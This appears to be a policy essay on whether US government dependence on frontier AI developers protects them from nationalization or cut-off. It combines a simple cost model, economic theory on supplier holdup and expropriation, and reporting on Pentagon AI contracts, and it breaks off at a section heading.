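# Government Dependence on AI Developers as a Protection Against State Takeover

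## State control of AI developers and the claim that dependence prevents it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and several of them now sell to defence and intelligence agencies. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that the US military is adopting AI for recruiting, logistics, cybersecurity, intelligence and targeting, and mostly rents the technology from a handful of companies. Anthropic's models were the first of their kind on the military's classified networks. Toh and Mullins write that in some cases the armed forces depend so heavily on one vendor that they cannot easily switch to another, even a better one.

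Some argue that a government that depends on a developer for defence, intelligence and everyday administration will not risk disrupting that developer. Such a government would therefore avoid punishing or dropping the company, and would not take it over.

The strongest case for the claim comes from the practical effects of dependence. An agency puts a model on a classified network, its staff learn to work with it, contractors write software around it, and eventually the agency's procedures rely on it. Few companies can supply an equivalent, and moving the work to one of them takes months. Any hostile step against the developer then puts running operations at risk, and the officials who would have to approve the step are often the ones whose operations would stop. Taking over the company would give the state the current model, but models age quickly, and the next one depends on researchers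 and engineers who can resign. The company need not threaten anybody, because officials can work out the damage themselves. Since the reliance grows contract by contract, it may be too deep to undo by the time some alarming event makes the government want control.

Several publications already make parts of this argument. *AI's False Gods* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of an arms race with China shields American AI companies from regulation and helps make them "not just too big, but too strategically important, to fail". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how the companies have encouraged this idea by increasingly presenting themselves as essential to national security. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht argues that OpenAI benefits from growing large enough to raise the cost of ending government support,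 whether or not a bailout ever comes. He compares OpenAI to the British East India Company, which Britain propped up in the 1770s because its collapse would have damaged imperial trade and administration.

All three accounts are about rescue, subsidy or regulation, so extending the claim to takeover requires a separate argument. A government that would never let a company fail might still be willing to own it. Britain rescued the East India Company in the 1770s, then transferred the company's rule over India to the Crown in 1858.

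### What there is to prevent

Governments have often taken charge of technologies that change what a state can do. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes the stronger claim that every technology with both civilian and military uses that materially altered state power has come under government authority in its national security applications. Nuclear technology began under that authority, in the wartime Manhattan Project. Such authority can also stop well short of ownership, as in telecommunications, where private companies built the networks and governments later regulated them and required access for national security purposes.

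*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a possible "US National Project", in which the government races to build advanced AI and gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. They consider such a project unacceptably dangerous and would prefer an international halt. But they doubt that the present light-touch arrangement can last, because they expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance.

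Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls on the American left to expropriate the AI industry, which he regards as deeply dangerous. He describes the industry as embedding itself in the security state and sees this as a reason to confiscate it.

Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned in March 2026 that if Silicon Valley took away office jobs and also let the military down, the result would be "nationalization of our technology" (Fortune, 2026). This is close to the dependence claim in reverse, because it suggests that a company invites a takeover by refusing to serve the military and can expect to be left alone if it cooperates.

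### Degrees of state control

Nationalization usually means that a state takes a private company into public ownership. The term "soft nationalization", which entered AI policy discussions in 2024, means growing state control through contracts, reviews, equity stakes and orders, without full public ownership. The reasoning is that a government cares mostly about certain uses of AI, such as weapons and cyber operations, and about keeping the technology from rivals, and that it can control these without running a large commercial business. Possible measures include inspectors inside the company, security clearances for researchers and seats on the board. On this account, a government uses more of these measures as its security worries grow, and buys or seizes the company only as a last resort.

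Control over a developer can take at least five forms, which leave progressively less to the owners.

| Form of control | What the government can do | What the owners keep | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | See safety tests and learn of large computing clusters | All decisions | The 2023 US executive order on AI |
| Conditions on release | Delay a model or restrict who may use it | Ownership and most business decisions | The temporary US restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026 |
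| Compelled service | Order the company to supply the state, or to serve it first | Ownership, management and other customers | Priority orders under the Defense Production Act |
| Operating control | Choose the managers and decide what the company does | Shares, and perhaps some of the profit | The US conservatorship of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 |
| Ownership | Decide everything, as majority or sole owner | At most a minority share or compensation | The US government's majority stake in General Motors in 2009 |

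A state takes over a company when it starts running the company or takes ownership of it. A seizure is a takeover without the owners' consent. Buying a minority stake is usually not a takeover, and such purchases have become common. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that the US government holds shares in 40 companies.

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a more recent account published in the Cairo Review in June 2026, divides American policy into stages. The first is visibility, in which companies must report to the government, submit models for evaluation and disclose computing clusters. The second is conditional permission, in which the government gains a say over who may use a model and whether the company may release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The third is operational integration, which combines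 classified development, government direction of computing capacity and agencies' dependence on what they buy. The article treats full nationalization as a serious option only if these arrangements disappoint the government or if there is a crisis.

An article in The Cairo Review predicts that American developers will probably stay private and come to resemble defence contractors, with security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. A direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that would be hard to settle quickly. China has less need to own its companies because it has stronger means of steering them. Nationalization could also set China back, since a laboratory that lost its best researchers might fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power.

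How far the United States has moved along this path is partly a matter of interpretation. An executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing and set up a voluntary 30-day channel for developers to give the government access to a model before release. But The Cairo Review also mentions reports that AI executives already believe the government expects early access. The pressure became more open in October, when a senior defence official vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

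### Cutting off a supplier and taking it over

A government can also act against a developer without gaining any control over it. In a cut-off, the government stops buying from the company or bars others from using its products, but leaves its ownership unchanged. Cut-offs and takeovers affect the government's own work differently, though people often speak of them as milder and harsher versions of the same punishment.

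Suppose a coastguard plans its rescue flights with a model from a company called Larkfield, and would need nine months to get a competitor's model working. If the government ends its contract with Larkfield, the planners lose the model immediately and spend nine months with older software. Larkfield loses a customer but keeps its owners, staff and technology. If the government takes Larkfield over instead, the owners lose their company, but the planners may be able to keep using the model without interruption. They would lose it only if the takeover went wrong, for instance because the engineers who maintained the model walked out.

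American law has separate tools for excluding a supplier and for compelling one. A supply chain risk designation lets agencies exclude a supplier's products on security grounds. When the government announced such a designation against Anthropic in 2026, it also told military contractors to end their commercial dealings with the company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) describes it as a set of powers over defence preparedness and the domestic industrial base. The original Act also included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Act is therefore mainly a way to obtain goods and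 services, and a government that wanted to seize an AI developer would probably need another legal basis.

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed for some weeks in the autumn of 2025. The next expiry date was 30 September 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* covers a bill that would extend them for another five years.

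Lawyers also disagree about what the Act could compel an AI company to do. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the answer depends on what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities help both sides. Apart from rare uses of the Act, the United States has to persuade private companies to work for it, according to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025).

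Compelled service differs from a cut-off because the government keeps the service, and from a takeover because the owners keep the company. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, called it contradictory to threaten the same company with both exclusion and compelled service, because exclusion implies that its technology is a security risk, while compulsion implies that it is essential.

### Triggers for greater control

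A trigger is an event or capability threshold at which a government is expected or authorised to assume more control over a developer. Some triggers are only forecasts by outside observers, but a legislature can also write one into law, giving officials new powers when a defined event occurs. In the United States, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The Cairo Review interprets the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning rather than immediate policy.

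The same article lists four triggers that could move Washington towards operational integration or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold in cyber operations, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning. The pressure is greater if the developer itself admits that general release would be unsafe.
- The government loses visibility, for example because it learns of a major training run too late or cannot evaluate the result independently.
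- The military comes to depend on frontier models for cyber operations, targeting support, autonomous systems, logistics or strategic warning.
- A geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough or evidence that a rival has combined frontier models with its military or intelligence systems in a threatening way.

This list includes military dependence as a reason for the state to take more control, which contradicts the claim that dependence protects the developer. If a military needs a model to warn it of an attack, its government may be afraid to disturb the company that maintains the model. But it may equally decide that no private company should be able to withdraw or restrict something so important. The Cairo Review expects the second reaction, at least where the company resists. Its first condition for nationalization in China is that a laboratory has become strategically indispensable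 and refuses state guidance.

Even so, the article expects the American government to demand assured access and the right to override the company's restrictions from a developer on which its military depends. A government could obtain both by contract or by order, without taking ownership. It remains to be settled whether dependence restrains a government or pushes it towards control, and whether the answer is the same for a cut-off as for a takeover. The answer may also depend on whether the developer is still willing to provide the service.

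## How dependence changes a government's decision

A deliberately simplified model helps to distinguish between what a dependent government would lose if it cut off a developer and what it would lose if it took over the company. The model doesn't come from a published source, but each of its parts is based on older work on power, suppliers and expropriation.

### A simple model

Let m be the monthly value of the developer's service to the government, and let r be the replacement time, meaning the months the government needs to move its work to another supplier. The government's exposure, E, is the value it would lose if the service stopped until a replacement was working:

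E = m × r

A government that cuts off a developer loses all of E. Officials may still want to do so, for example to warn other suppliers or because they think the product is insecure, but the benefit has to be larger than E. Each extra month of replacement time therefore makes a cut-off less attractive.

A government deciding whether to take over the company risks losing some of the service either way. If the company stays independent, it may refuse, restrict or alter what it provides. The withholding risk, p, is the share of E that the government expects to lose in this way. If the government takes the company over, it no longer has to fear a refusal, but the service may suffer because staff leave or systems fail. The takeover loss, k, is the share of E lost for such reasons. Control would also bring the government other gains, G, such as a say over who else may use the technology. The other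 drawbacks of a takeover, C, are compensation, legal expenses and political damage.

Leaving the company alone costs the government pE. Taking it over brings G but costs kE and C. A takeover therefore pays if G − kE − C is greater than −pE, or, rearranged:

G + (p − k)E > C

Dependence affects this decision only through the term (p − k)E. When k is greater than p, the government expects to lose more of the service by owning the company than by leaving it alone. The term is then negative, and more dependence makes a takeover less attractive. When p is greater than k, more dependence is a reason to take the company over, though it always discourages a cut-off. If everyone who could run the model would walk out after a takeover, k would be 1, and the takeover would interrupt the service as badly as a cut-off.

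Suppose Larkfield, the company in the coastguard example, now supplies a whole defence ministry with a service worth $1 billion a month. The ministry would need 24 months to replace the service, so its exposure is $24 billion. If Larkfield is a reliable supplier whose engineers would hate to work for the state, p might be 0.1 and k might be 0.4. Dependence then adds $7.2 billion to the case against a takeover. If Larkfield often refuses requests but its engineers would stay under new management, p might be 0.5 and k might be 0.2, and dependence adds $7.2 billion to the case for a takeover. If replacement took seven months, exposure would fall to $7 billion and both figures would fall to $2.1 billion.

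The table adds invented values for the other terms, with G at $10 billion and C at $15 billion.

| Larkfield's situation | Replacement time | (p − k)E | G + (p − k)E | Does a takeover pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, but engineers would leave | 24 months | −$7.2 billion | $2.8 billion | No |
| Reliable, but engineers would leave | 7 months | −$2.1 billion | $7.9 billion | No |
| Often refuses, but engineers would stay | 24 months | +$7.2 billion | $17.2 billion | Yes |
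| Often refuses, but engineers would stay | 7 months | +$2.1 billion | $12.1 billion | No |

The ministry takes Larkfield from its owners only when the company is both uncooperative and hard to replace. In that case, the owners would be safer if the ministry could replace the company more quickly, because it would no longer need to own Larkfield to protect itself. The usual claim is the opposite, that a company is safer the harder it is to replace.

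The easiest quantity in the model to observe is probably r, and the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude models in 2026 gave a rare chance to measure it. Estimates of p and k are much less certain because they depend on how a company and its staff would behave in a situation that may never arise.

### Dependence as a source of power

*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) gives the classic sociological account of how dependence creates power. It treats power as a feature of a relationship, so calling somebody powerful means little unless we say over whom. In Emerson's account, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence grows with how much B wants what A can provide, and shrinks as B finds other ways to get it. The monthly value m and the replacement time r roughly measure these two factors.

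Emerson also stressed that dependence is usually mutual. When two parties depend on each other equally, each keeps its power to do the other great harm. A developer may need the government as a customer, and it certainly needs the government's permission to operate and the protection of its courts. A ministry that could not work for two years without Larkfield might still be able to ruin Larkfield in a month. The claim that dependence protects a developer rests only on the government's dependence, which does not by itself show which side would give way.

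### Why a dependent buyer may want to own its supplier

Economists have studied a similar problem between private companies. In *Asset specificity and holdups*, Klein (2009) defines specific assets as assets worth much more inside a particular business relationship than outside it. His example is Fisher Body, which greatly expanded its capacity in 1919 to make car bodies for General Motors. If General Motors had stopped buying, Fisher could not have moved that capacity quickly or cheaply to other carmakers. A company in this position is open to hold-up, in which its partner exploits its lack of alternatives to demand better terms.

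A buyer can face the same danger. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, explains that many companies may compete for the initial contract, but that investment and experience gained during the work can leave the buyer with very few realistic suppliers at renewal. No contract can cover every disturbance, and when a serious one occurs, each side is tempted to exploit its advantage. Williamson predicts that as this mutual dependence deepens, the two businesses will tend to come under common ownership.

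Williamson's example is Boeing, which hired Vought Aircraft Industries to build the highly specialised fuselage of the 787 airliner. He considered this Boeing's most serious outsourcing mistake because the work needed constant adjustment and large investments specific to the project. Boeing later took control of the plant. For a company in Boeing's position, dependence was a reason to absorb the supplier, as it is in the model when p is greater than k.

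The comparison with governments is limited because Boeing bought the plant in a commercial deal, whereas a government might seize a company whose owners and staff object. But even a friendly purchase can damage the supplier. Williamson considers a buyer that promises to let its new division work exactly as before and to intervene only when doing so helps. The promise is hard to trust. The new owner controls the accounts and can shift earnings away from the division, careless use of equipment may go unnoticed for a long time, and office politics grow in a larger organisation. People who used to profit from good work then have less reason to do it. This suggests that k is above zero even if nobody resigns.

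The parties can also manage dependence without common ownership by putting something valuable at risk to bind themselves. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, compares this to an exchange of hostages. He distinguishes such commitments, which support cooperation, from threats, which one side uses to gain an advantage over a rival.

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, works this out for a supplier that must invest in special equipment before it knows whether the buyer will confirm an order. Suppose the product's value to the buyer is equally likely to turn out to be any amount from $0 to $100. The supplier spends $10 in advance on equipment it cannot reuse, and another $20 if production goes ahead. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier must charge about $35.50 to break even on average. If the buyer agrees to pay $10 on cancelling, the price falls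 to $30. The buyer also confirms more orders, because it now does so whenever the product is worth more to it than the $20 spent on production.

A government could offer a developer similar terms, such as a cancellation fee or a guaranteed minimum purchase, in return for a government-specific model. The developer would then have less reason to withhold its service, which would lower p. But the fee would also add to the cost of a later cut-off, and the investment it encouraged could lengthen the replacement time.

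A party holding a hostage may invent an excuse to keep it. Williamson therefore notes that it can be safer to offer something the giver values and the holder does not want. An AI developer is somewhat like this if its value depends on people who would leave after a takeover, because its owners would lose a great deal and the state would gain little.

### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, who studied multinational companies at Harvard, described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) how a company's position can weaken once it has invested. He called this the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) summarises the argument. A government that wants a foreign company to open a mine has to offer good terms, because the company can go elsewhere. Once the mine exists, the company cannot move it. Local people learn how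 to run it, and the government can raise taxes, impose new conditions or expropriate the owners.

The theory fitted the nationalisations of mines and oilfields in the early 1970s better than it fitted manufacturing or high technology. Eden and colleagues explain that governments found it harder to copy what manufacturers knew, and that a company could keep its bargaining position by continuing to supply new technology. In the Mexican car industry, power even shifted from the government to the companies. The government was strongest when foreign carmakers first wanted to enter the market, and the companies gained power as they built relationships with local suppliers and customers.

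A frontier developer has something in common with both industries. A trained model and the data centre that runs it are like a mine because the owner has already paid for them and a government could seize them. The next model is more like the new technology that kept governments dependent on manufacturers. Takeover loss will therefore tend to be higher when much of the service's value lies in future improvements than when the existing model already does what the government needs.

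Allies can help a company get compensation even when they can't prevent its nationalisation. The American copper company Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside Chile, and it received nearly full compensation when the Chilean government nationalised it in 1971. Anaconda, another American copper company, had no domestic alliances and received nothing. In the model's terms, Kennecott's allies raised C, but not enough to prevent the takeover.

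Vernon wrote mainly about foreign companies, while American developers deal with their own government. But Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*, notes that by his last book Vernon saw home governments also making growing demands. Host governments asked established companies, "What have you done for me lately?", and a government that already has a working model could ask its developer the same question.

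### The value of future cooperation

A government may leave a profitable company alone because it wants the company to keep investing. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990 working paper, published in a journal in 1994) models this idea mathematically. In each period, the company decides how much to invest, and the investment produces output. The government can then accept its agreed share or confiscate everything. No court can stop it from confiscating, but if it does, the company never invests there again.

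An agreement lasts only if the government always prefers keeping it to breaking it. For a government that cares only about the total value it receives, the condition is:

agreed share now + present value of future cooperation ≥ everything it could seize now

Suppose this year's output is worth $10 billion and the government's share is $3 billion. If the government values future cooperation at $8 billion, keeping the agreement is worth $11 billion, more than the $10 billion it would get by confiscating the output, so the company is safe. If that value falls to $6 billion, keeping the agreement is worth only $9 billion, and the government does better by confiscating.

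The best agreement for the company therefore delays payments to the government, so that the government always has something to wait for. Investment starts low, because a large early investment would be too tempting to seize, and rises as the promised payments come closer. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical companies invested in stages, though this was less efficient, so that they would have something new to offer when governments pressed them. An AI developer that releases better models every few months has something new to offer in much the same way, even though it doesn't schedule releases for that purpose.

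A government is most tempted to confiscate when output is unusually high. A model with alarming new abilities could create such a moment, because the government would suddenly have far more to gain by seizing it. Dependence on the developer would then restrain the government only if officials expected the developer's later models to be even better and thought those models would not appear under state control.

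Much of this protection depends on the assumption that the government cannot run the project itself. Thomas and Worrall say that if it could, but less efficiently, this would add a term to the value of seizing the project without changing the character of their results. It would still make confiscation more tempting. Their assumption corresponds to a very high k in the terms used here. For an AI developer, k depends largely on whether the researchers would stay and how much of their knowledge exists only in their heads.

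### Whether a developer could threaten to leave

An AI company that could move abroad would have strong leverage against a government that threatened to take it over. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that American developers do not have this option because they would have to move their chips, staff, money and intellectual property to escape the government's reach, and the president can block most of this without asking Congress.

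AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, and shipping a company's own chips abroad counts as an export. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign party has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood expects the government to interpret this phrase broadly enough to cover a departing developer. The developer could hardly leave in secret, because it would need to move millions of chips, while smugglers often move a few thousand at a time.

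A developer could abandon its American assets and start again elsewhere. But it would lose its investors and its access to major banks, and the government could pressure chip manufacturers not to supply it. Redwood thinks only a company extremely far ahead of its competitors could survive this.

The argument depends partly on a forecast of what a president would want to do. In a reply to a reader of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, the author accepted that lenient chip exports were weak evidence of a more permissive administration. But chip exports bring profits and jobs to American companies, whereas a developer's departure would send some of its profits abroad.

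If Redwood is right, developers can no longer resist regulation by threatening to leave the country, as they have already tried to do. But one motive for a takeover also becomes weaker, because a government that can order a company to stay does not need to own it to keep it in the country. This reduces G. Redwood considers blocking an exit much easier than nationalising, since precedent requires Congress to consent to a seizure of private property. It expects that export controls would stop a departure well before any nationalisation.

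Redwood concedes that these measures would probably not stop individual employees from leaving with their own money, but doubts that those who left could remember enough to build a competitive company. That is only partly reassuring for a government considering a takeover, because engineers who resign may damage the service just by no longer maintaining it.

### Where the model can mislead

The inequality assumes that a government adds up gains and losses before acting. Some governments have expropriated companies out of anger or conviction. Thomas and Worrall mention Cuba, where Fidel Castro declared in 1960, "We'll take and take until not even the nails of their shoes are left." A leader who wants to punish a company may count the punishment as a very large gain, or ignore E altogether, and dependence then offers little protection. Such cases are memorable but may not be typical. Between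 1960 and 1976, 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 companies to give up their holdings, and a study that Thomas and Worrall cite found mass ideological expropriation in only a small minority of those countries. Elsewhere, governments mostly used forced sales as one of several ways to gain more control over foreign investors.

A government also has several decision-makers, and a cut-off would affect each differently. The ministry that uses Larkfield's model would suffer the interruption, the treasury would pay the compensation, and the head of government might get the political credit. If the office ordering the cut-off would bear only $2 billion of the $24 billion exposure, it may act as though the total were $2 billion. The dependent ministry, meanwhile, might delay or weaken an order that made sense for the government as a whole. Dependence therefore protects a company best when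 the people who rely on it can block the decision.

The company's actions can also change the values in the model. Emerson argued that using a power advantage encourages the weaker side to reduce its dependence, for instance by wanting the service less or by finding other sources. Suppose Larkfield, whose p was 0.1 and k was 0.4, refuses an important request, and the ministry raises its estimate of p to 0.5. Dependence had counted for $7.2 billion against a takeover and now counts for $2.4 billion in favour. The ministry will probably also start preparing a replacement, and once it can switch in seven months, the $2.4 billion falls to $0.7 billion. But officials can stop trusting a supplier in a day, and a replacement takes months to build, so a developer that uses its leverage may be most exposed to a takeover soon afterwards, while the government still depends on it.

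Threats can also affect the outcome without being carried out. Emerson regarded power as a potential that exists even when nobody uses it. A government that merely mentions a takeover may frighten a developer into cooperating, which lowers p and leaves the company in private hands. But the developer has to believe the threat. As exposure grows, a threat to cut the company off becomes less believable, while a threat to take it over may become more believable if p is greater than k. Threats can also fail. According to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic was meant to change the company's terms of service, but the dispute ended in the supply chain risk designation instead.

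A threat can also lose its force once somebody carries it out. In the 1960s American law required the president to suspend aid to countries that expropriated American companies without honouring their obligations. Thomas and Worrall report that the United States applied this rule only once, in 1963, after Sri Lanka had nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of several American companies. Sri Lanka had already lost the aid, so it then nationalised almost all the remaining facilities. A developer that withdrew its service would face a similar problem, because the government would already be suffering the loss it had feared and might recover part of the service by taking the company over.

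## How AI developers become embedded in government

An agency that has just started trying out a model can drop it and lose almost nothing. Replacement time, the r in the inequality, grows as the agency builds on the service. The agency usually starts with a pilot or discounted licence, then gets the service through security accreditation, installs it on classified networks and connects it to the agency's data and software. Staff learn to use the product and eventually design workflows around one model. Some of these steps tie the agency to the developer, others tie it mostly to a cloud provider or software contractor, and a few make it easier to leave.

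### Trials and near-free licences

American civilian agencies got frontier models almost for free. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, negotiates one deal for all agencies through a programme called OneGov. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic offered Claude for $1 to all three branches of government. Google then offered Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency, and in September xAI offered Grok at $0.42 for 18 months.

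An agency that pays so little for a licence has no investment to protect. Since four companies made nearly the same offer, it could also take several licences and compare the products. The difficulty comes at renewal, when staff have had a year to get used to a product that the agency has never had to budget for.

Suppose a tax office pays Larkfield $1 for a year's use of a chatbot by 5,000 clerks, and Larkfield then asks for a commercial price. Retraining the clerks on a competitor's product would take four hours each, at $60 an hour, for a total cost of $1.2 million. In the first year after the trial, Larkfield can therefore charge up to $240 more per clerk than the competitor before the tax office would save money by switching. This is a form of lock-in, but the clerks could still switch within a few weeks. A company can therefore have some power over the price even when its customer could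 replace it quickly.

### The Pentagon's contracts

In July 2025, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025).

A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, and it can spend far less. The government obligates money only when it legally commits a definite sum, which it often does in instalments as it orders work. In its notice of OpenAI's award, the department listed an initial obligation of just under $2 million, about 1% of the ceiling. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025), the four companies compete for individual task orders, so one could earn much more than another.

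Most federal contracts also let the government end them whenever doing so is in its interest, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. After such a termination for convenience, the supplier can recover the cost of work already done and reasonable winding-up expenses, but not the profit it expected from the rest of the contract. The July awards are prototype "other transaction" agreements, which The Decoder describes as flexible arrangements outside the standard procurement rules. The parties negotiate their own terms for ending these agreements.

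The legal commitment is therefore weak, and a $200 million ceiling does little to protect a developer from being cut off. But prototype agreements favour the companies that already hold them. If the department chose the participants competitively and the prototype succeeds, American law lets it award the production work to the same company without another competition.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes what the department bought in much more detail. The outlet sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract records, though the government had blacked out large parts. The prototypes covered by these agreements later became the basis of the AI tools on the department's classified networks.

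All four agreements provide for an exchange of information. The companies agreed to brief officials on their models' performance and likely developments, comment on the department's plans for adopting AI, and forecast the risks of their products. They also agreed to train military staff and to run exercises in which officials and company experts act out possible crises. In return, the department could brief them on missions and threats, share its plans for adopting AI, and provide datasets for testing models on military tasks.

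This exchange can make it harder for the department to leave a developer in a way that a software licence does not. A developer that knows which tests matter to the military can improve its next model accordingly, while a newcomer has to guess. The department may also come to rely on its suppliers for advice about what to buy. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that it is a conflict of interest for companies to report on the risks of their own products. Her concern was safety, but a similar conflict arises when a buyer takes purchasing advice from sellers. Still, the department gets this advice from four competitors, which strengthens them more as a group than individually.

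Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions before releasing the records. Under an amendment dated 27 February 2026, OpenAI will embed engineers with the military to help staff install and use its system, and they may work as close to operations as the combatant commands. Embedded engineers make a system useful sooner, but they also learn things about it that the agency's own staff may never learn, which lengthens replacement time and raises takeover loss.

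### Accreditation and classified networks

Before an agency can use a model on official data, security staff must approve both the product and the cloud that hosts it. The Defense Department grades cloud services by "Impact Level", and Level 5 is the highest grade for sensitive unclassified data.

The history of GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's internal portal for commercial AI tools, gives a rough idea of how long it takes to add a supplier. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its only model. About two months later, the department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* that ChatGPT would follow. Staff could not use ChatGPT until 31 August 2026, when Grok also arrived (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Adding a well-known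 product for unclassified office work therefore took more than six months after the announcement. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing, though contract talks or technical work may have taken some of that time.

During those months Google was the only supplier on the portal, so if the department had fallen out with Google in the spring, it would have had no approved alternative there. Now a user who dislikes Gemini can pick another model from the same portal. Accreditation protects a supplier while its competitors wait for approval, but most of that protection disappears once they are approved.

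Claude was supposed to join the portal as well, but a dispute over permitted uses ended that plan.

Classified networks are a bigger obstacle because they are cut off from the public internet. The developer has to get its model running on approved machines in secure facilities, and the people who maintain it need security clearances. Anthropic's early lead on these networks was valuable for that reason, but it did not last. Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says that by May 2026 the department had signed agreements for classified work with OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI. These agreements remove part of the delay in replacing any one supplier, though a new supplier's model may not yet be able to do everything its predecessor did.

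### Government versions of commercial models

Developers sell government-specific models under their own names, and the differences from the public products vary a good deal.

| Product | Developer | Main difference from the public product |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Anthropic | Refuses less often when given classified material; handles intelligence documents and relevant foreign languages better |
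| ChatGPT Gov | OpenAI | Close to ChatGPT Enterprise, but an agency can run it in its own Microsoft Azure cloud |
| ChatGPT Mil | OpenAI | Runs on GenAI.mil for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration |
| Gemini for Government | Google | Combines Gemini with search, research and agent tools in a cloud approved for government data |
| Grok for Government | xAI | Offers Grok to agencies, with custom models for national security customers |

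ChatGPT Gov and ChatGPT Mil differ from standard ChatGPT mainly in where they run and who may use them. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* describes ChatGPT Mil as an everyday assistant. A competitor can match these products by getting its own cloud approved. Claude Gov is harder to match because Anthropic changed how the model behaves. A competitor would have to do similar training and then convince intelligence staff that the result was as good.

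Two documents among the records The Intercept received suggested that the department had asked OpenAI to minimise refusals of military requests. OpenAI and the department said these were drafts released by mistake, and that the final contract had no such provision. If developers did agree to reduce refusals, withholding risk would fall.

### Users, agents and data

GenAI.mil has grown quickly. In a June speech reported by the trade news site DefenseScoop (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had gone from 80,000 AI users in December to 1.5 million. In September, an official said more than 2 million people had used GenAI.mil in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The portal is open to about 3 million people (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).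 Within two months of the launch, five of the six military branches had made it their preferred AI platform (DefenseScoop, *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*).

These numbers show that many people use the portal, but they are weak evidence of how much anyone depends on it. Michael also said that the 1.5 million were using AI every day, which is hard to reconcile with the department's statistics. CDAO (2026) reported that 1.6 million people had generated "tens of millions of prompts" in the first six months. Even 90 million prompts would be only 56 per person, or about two a week. Many people joined late, so the typical rate was probably somewhat higher by June, but 1.5 million people sending one prompt a day would generate 45 million in a month. Many people evidently used the portal only occasionally and would lose little if Gemini became unavailable.

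Training such users doesn't tie them closely to one developer either, because the main chatbots work in similar ways. Someone who has learned to check Gemini's answers for mistakes can use the same skill with ChatGPT. Switching is harder for staff who have learned features specific to one product, such as its method for building agents.

In April, DefenseScoop (2026) described military staff using the portal to build agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps. By June, staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of them. Vincent reports that staff can also create custom versions of ChatGPT for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms. An office that used to have a clerk who knew the travel rules may now have an agent to fill in the forms, and after a few staff changes perhaps nobody remembers how to do the job without it.

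In June the department also began moving the data behind GAMECHANGER, its search engine for defence policy documents, into GenAI.mil, starting with Google's Gemini Enterprise. The government still owns the documents and could connect them to another model later, but a competitor would then have to build and test its own connection, while Google's would already be working.

### Who owns what in Maven

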